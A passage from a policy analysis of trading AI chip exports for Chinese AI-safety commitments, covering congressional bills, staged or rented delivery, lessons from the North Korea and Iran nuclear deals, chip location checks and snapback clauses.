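One could argue that if the controls are becoming less effective, Washington should trade them soon, while Beijing still wants them gone. McGuire draws the opposite conclusion because he expects the controls to constrain China more as training needs grow. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time. If he is right, the United States would be giving up the controls just as they became most valuable, though it could also ask for much more in return.

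The choice depends partly on what China would get. Chatham House's point is strongest against an offer of finished chips and weakest against an offer of chipmaking tools, which would also be the most dangerous concession for Washington.

Chatham House favours extra controls, including on cloud access to models, but thinks they would work only if allied countries adopted them together. The controls would also give Washington other things to trade, such as supervised use of a model to defend Chinese hospitals and banks against hackers. The Brookings essay mentions that a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and that Anthropic's chief executive refused. Triolo called the idea "politically radioactive". But access to a model is easier to limit than a shipment of chips, because the model's owner can monitor customers' use and cut them off.

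### What Congress would allow

Congress was moving against any such trade by late 2026. In November, after a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, which MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, summarises:

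| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips | The president could not offer the best chips alone |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track their chips | Washington could sell chips on condition that they stayed in a known place |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more chipmaking tools | The United States could not easily offer a freeze on tool controls |
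| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department more authority over rented computing power | The department would have more restrictions it could relax |

The first three were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to keep the chip measures in the final package, so Tim Scott's approval was the last they needed. If the bill passes with the Blackwell ban and the MATCH Act intact, Washington will have little left to offer quickly except more H200s, fewer Entity List restrictions and looser rules on remote access. Beijing has complained about all of these restrictions, but none of the concessions would give it a secure chip supply.

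Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, but this is unlikely to help a deal that trades chip access for Chinese commitments. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, supports the export measures in the defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, joined Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim at a news conference on Trump's meeting with Xi in September, when Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with China. Nicholas Burns, President Biden's ambassador to China, has called for a "complete ban" on selling China advanced semiconductors.

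A Democratic Congress would probably be even more suspicious of a chip deal Trump negotiated with Xi. But Beijing might value a concession more if Congress had voted for it, since a later president would find it harder to reverse.

Talks that don't offer chip access in exchange for Chinese commitments are much easier politically. On 13 November, MacCarthy predicted that the scandal would lead to tighter controls but wouldn't stop the AI dialogue. Within a week, Washington issued its remote access rule, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen.

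### The proposals compared

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members own advanced chips under supervision but deny them to outsiders, which in effect makes it the largest chips-for-commitments trade proposed. It is also the only proposal here that covers all four of a guarantor's tasks (restraint at home, withholding, inspection and punishment).

| Proposal | United States gives | China gives | Guarantor tasks covered | Left out |
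|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Looser chip controls if needed, plus the same limits as China | Review before release and no powerful open weights | Restraint at home, withholding weights | Which controls to lift, inspections, penalties |
| Chinese position in Geneva, according to *MAD problem* | An end to the chip controls | Talks on AI safety | None | Any commitment beyond talking |
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised access to chips and a cap on its own training | The same cap, inspections and export bans | All four | A reason for Washington to give up its lead |
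| McGuire | Modest limits on its own AI, but no chips | Limits on its AI | Restraint at home | China's role in restricting others |
| Beall, in Townhall | Cooperation on two dangers, with tighter chip controls | Cooperation on the same dangers | None yet | Open weights, any specific limit |
| Singer, Sheehan and Brookings | Testing methods and safety practices | The same | None, though shared tests could help inspectors | Chips, binding limits, penalties |
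| MacCarthy's certificates | Access to American hosting sites for models that pass | Tested models and perhaps matching rules | Restraint at home, withholding weights | Chips, sites outside US control |
| Center for American Progress | Talks on slowing its own frontier development | The same | Restraint at home, if the talks succeed | Chips, open weights, limits on others |

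## What makes a trade of chips for commitments hard to enforce?

No court could make the United States or China honour a trade of chips for commitments, so each would want the other to go first. If the chips came first, China could quickly abandon its commitments, and the United States could not take the chips back. If China's commitments came first, the United States could benefit from them and then refuse the export licences.

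### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each has military secrets and good reasons to bluff. But even two states that understand each other perfectly can fail to settle if both can see that one would later gain by breaking the deal.

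Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. For states, suppose p₁ is a country's chance of winning a war if it strikes first and p₂ its chance if its rival does. The two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of what they are fighting over, are c₁ and c₂. A settlement can hold only if:

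p₁ − p₂ < c₁ + c₂

Suppose striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent, and war would cost each side 10 percent of the prize. The gain from striking first (0.3) is then larger than the two sides' combined costs (0.2), so no settlement would last. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. More often, an advantage from striking first only leaves fewer settlements that would hold.

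In a chips-for-safety trade, the temptation comes after a delivery. China would have reason to keep its commitments as long as:

F + L > G

F is the value of the chips not yet delivered, which falls to zero once the last chip arrives. L is anything else China would lose by breaking the deal, such as trade or reputation. G is what China would gain by breaking it, such as the users its companies would win by publishing a powerful model.

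The economist Schelling suggests a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Suppose two people each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each has a reason to keep paying so that the other will too.

Repetition doesn't help when a single betrayal can destroy the victim, as with the gunslingers. Small steps therefore suit a chip trade only if no single delivery could give China a decisive lead. That seems a safe assumption for tens of thousands of chips, since China already had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. It is less safe if AI will soon improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

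### A million chips, delivered three ways

Suppose the United States sells China a million H200-class chips, each useful for four years, and China promises to keep dangerous model weights private. China keeps the promise for one year and then withdraws. A chip-year is one chip working for one year.

If all the chips arrive on the first day, each has three years left when China withdraws:

1,000,000 × 3 = 3,000,000 chip-years

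Now suppose that Washington sends the chips in 16 equal batches of 62,500, one at the start of each quarter. China withdraws just before the fifth batch is due, and the four batches it has received have between 3 and 3.75 years left:

62,500 × (3 + 3.25 + 3.5 + 3.75) = 843,750 chip-years

If China rents the chips in a data centre abroad, the owner can cut off China's access on the day it withdraws from the deal, leaving it with none of the chips.

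| Method | Chips China holds at withdrawal | Chip-years used in the first year | Chip-years kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Quarterly batches | 250,000 | 156,250 | 843,750 |
| Rental | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Delivering the chips in quarterly batches cuts what China keeps by more than two-thirds. It also gives China less than a sixth as much computing power in the first year, so Beijing would probably offer less in return.

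Batches also lose their hold on China over time. China keeps the chips it already has whether or not it complies, so the only chips that give it a reason to comply are those still to come:

| End of year | Chip-years China would forfeit by withdrawing | Chip-years left in chips it already holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 843,750 |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | 1,437,500 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,781,250 |
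| 4 | 0 | 1,875,000 |

After the last batch ships at the end of the fourth year, Washington has nothing left to withhold. The two governments could avoid this by continually renewing the deal, since chips wear out and become obsolete and China would keep needing replacements.

These figures count a chip's fourth year as equal to its first, which overstates what China would keep if its aim is to train frontier models. If a chip's value falls 4.2-fold a year, as fast as frontier training requirements grow, about 76 percent of its four-year value comes in the first year. China would then keep only about a quarter of the value of the million chips. But the larger figures apply to running models, or to training a model that stays dangerous after better ones exist.

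The benefit to the United States is also temporary. If China withdrew after a year, its companies could immediately publish the weights of every dangerous model they had kept private, and nobody could recall those copies either.

### What China could not get back

Beijing would take a similar risk, because Washington can cut off chip sales, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Chatham House calls US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says even allies cannot plan around it.

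Congress might stop a president from keeping a promise to supply chips. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips that it doesn't ban outright. Chinese companies also have reason to worry about deals they have already made. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data-centre projects that served Chinese customers. Washington could later treat a company's chip rental as illegal, even if everyone thought it was legal at the time.

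Inspections would give the United States information that China could not take back. If China gave a treaty body a register of its chips, American officials would still have that information after the deal ended. They could use it to trace smugglers, choose targets for sanctions or, under the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, choose targets for sabotage.

China could also lose time building its own chip industry. A million H200s have slightly more processing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. With a supply that large, Beijing might postpone a new chip plant. If Washington cut off the chips two years later, the plant would be two years late, and its engineers would have missed two years of practice.

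### North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

The United States has twice traded economic benefits for nuclear limits with a government it distrusted. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. Under the 2015 deal, Iran cut back its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection, while the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions.

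| Step | Could the side that took it undo it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil for North Korea | No, but it could stop further shipments | The consortium suspended them in November 2002 |
| Reactors for North Korea | Yes, until it delivered them | The consortium never finished them |
| North Korea's freeze at Yongbyon | Yes, within months | It restarted its reactor in early 2003 |
| North Korea's halt to building two larger reactors | Only with great difficulty, because the sites decayed | It never completed them |
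| Sanctions relief for Iran | Yes, except for money already released | The United States restored its sanctions in 2018 |
| Iran's shipment of enriched uranium to Russia | Yes, by enriching more | It passed the deal's limit on its stockpile in July 2019 |
| Iran's filling of the Arak reactor's core with concrete | No | The old core stayed out of use |

The Agreed Framework followed Schelling's advice fairly closely. The oil came in instalments, and North Korea had to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production before it received the reactors' key nuclear parts. But the two sides never got that far. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel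 rods stored at Yongbyon, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The deal still delayed North Korea's plutonium programme by eight years, and the country permanently lost two large reactors. But leaving the fuel rods in North Korea was a serious weakness, because the country could go back to making plutonium as soon as the inspectors left. Iran's uranium had gone to Russia, so Iran had to enrich more to rebuild its stockpile. Where chips are kept would also matter a great deal.

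The Iran deal had a "snapback" clause in case of cheating. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could stop the sanctions from returning.

The snapback clause did nothing to stop President Trump from withdrawing the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them in stages. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September, and China and Russia rejected the snapback as legally invalid.

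The obvious lesson of the Iran deal for Beijing is that a partner can comply and still lose the benefits when a new US president takes office. Washington could take an equally discouraging lesson from North Korea.

A chip trade would be riskier than either nuclear deal in one respect, because the chips China received would help it if it chose to cheat. AI chips are the main physical input to the technology that the deal would limit. Fuel oil, by contrast, did little for North Korea's bomb programme, and the promised reactors were less suited to making weapons material than the ones it was giving up.

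### Smaller deliveries

Delivering the chips in batches limits the loss from any one breach and gives both governments time to learn whether they can trust each other. But this works only if inspectors can detect a breach before the next batch arrives. If confirming a breach took six months, two more batches of 62,500 chips each would reach China in the meantime.

Washington could start such a trade quickly, because its H200 licences already limit how many chips each company may buy. It has not tied those limits to anything the Chinese government does about AI.

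If chips were delivered in batches, Beijing might object that each batch gives Washington a new chance to add demands or cancel over an unrelated dispute. A company planning a large cluster also needs to know that the rest of the chips are coming. China could reduce its risk by dividing its commitments too, perhaps starting with tests of models before release and admitting inspectors only after several deliveries. But a deal meant to last many years would probably take longer to negotiate, because both sides would have to live with the terms and would hold out for better ones.

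### Renting instead of selling

Rental does the most to solve the problem that Washington can't recall exported chips, and a large rental market already exists. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres sent more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the Chinese customers that used its servers.

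The November 2026 rule gives Washington a way to control this market. A million H200s have about 1,300 times the processing performance that a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security officials review licence applications case by case. They could approve rentals while China kept its commitments and stop approving them if it didn't, but they have announced no such policy.

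A customer that is cut off keeps the models it has already trained. At 40 percent of peak speed, a million H200s on a single training run would take about three days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. China could therefore rent chips for a year, copy the finished weights home and leave the deal. Washington could ask data-centre operators to limit the size of training runs or report large ones, but that would raise the problem of inspection again.

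Chinese companies have shown they are willing to rent chips, but their government has more reason to hesitate. Renting chips would leave China more dependent on the United States than buying them, because a US order could cut off access overnight. Chinese firms would also have to process sensitive data abroad, and Chinese law restricts some of these transfers.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

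The Chip Security Act, which Congress plans to pass with the annual defence bill, would require exporters to verify where their advanced AI chips are. Campaigners at the Center for AI Safety support the act. They argue that Washington now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit. They say location checks could let officials approve more sales with less smuggling.

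One way to check is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds can have come from no farther away than:

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret code and put it in a device in Malaysia.

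Nvidia already has a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which combines these delays with data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It gave no date for the requirement to begin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool now monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is few compared with the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year.

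Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, which is mainly what the bill's sponsors want. But a chips-for-safety trade would send the chips to China legally, so inspectors would have to visit to tell a declared data centre in Shanghai from a military one across the city.

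The bill may also be slow to take effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, a blogger, admits to having no legal experience but quotes the main provisions directly. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill, and let it choose among several types, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random, or owners will move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

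The same version would let the department record the location and user of every advanced chip it allows abroad. Rehman wants to make this compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use the records. This is a good idea because inspectors in China could use them to compare the chips they found with the chips that had been sold.

Location checks can show that China has moved its chips, but they can't bring back the chips or stop them from working. Beijing also denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills in July 2026, as Chow reported. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Americans have raised security concerns too. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy,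 argues that the checks could make chips less secure for every buyer.

Commercial buyers may mind less. A sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. Chinese companies short of chips might make the same choice if their government let them.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

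A stronger safeguard would make purchased chips work like rented ones, running only with a digital authorisation that expired, for example, every 90 days. If China broke the deal, the issuer would stop sending new authorisations, and the chips would shut down or slow drastically when their current ones expired. In the example of a million chips delivered at once, China would get at most about 250,000 chip-years of use after withdrawing, instead of 3 million.

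Engineers know how to build the basic parts, but no leading AI chip on sale is known to work this way. The Chip Security Act would probably not change this quickly. Rehman reads it as giving the Commerce Department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, which could take until the end of 2030. By then, a chip delivered in early 2027 would be near the end of its four-year life.

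The chips would also be in China, where skilled engineers could open them and try to disable the lock. A method that worked on one chip might work on all of them. An authorisation system would therefore have to resist a government, which is much harder than stopping smugglers.

Beijing has the strongest reason to refuse this safeguard, because it would let Washington turn off the chips used by Chinese banks and hospitals as well as those in AI laboratories. A joint body could hold the keys instead and renew every authorisation unless inspectors found a breach. That would protect China from a sudden change in American policy, but Washington would have to give up its power to act alone. Nvidia might resist too, since it argued publicly in 2025 against building kill switches into chips.

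### Controls that return by themselves

Washington could also write an expiry date for the looser rules into the deal, so that its controls would return on that date unless each government confirmed that the other was complying. This wouldn't recover chips already delivered, but it would make the threat to stop deliveries more credible, because no official would have to make the unpopular decision to end a profitable trade.

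No such clause exists for AI chips. Beijing would ask who decides whether it has broken the deal, and after the Iranian case it would be unlikely to let a single Western government trigger the penalty. It would also want protection if Washington broke its word. Iran had declared in the 2015 deal that it could stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned, but when it relied on this in 2019, the United States had already cut off much of Iran's income.

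China is better placed than the United States to protect itself, because its suspended rare-earth rules already work like a snapback, returning in January 2027 unless it extends the suspension. A deal could also bring the rules back if Washington stopped licensing chips while China was complying. Both governments would then quickly lose something by leaving, although an unrelated trade dispute could also end the deal.
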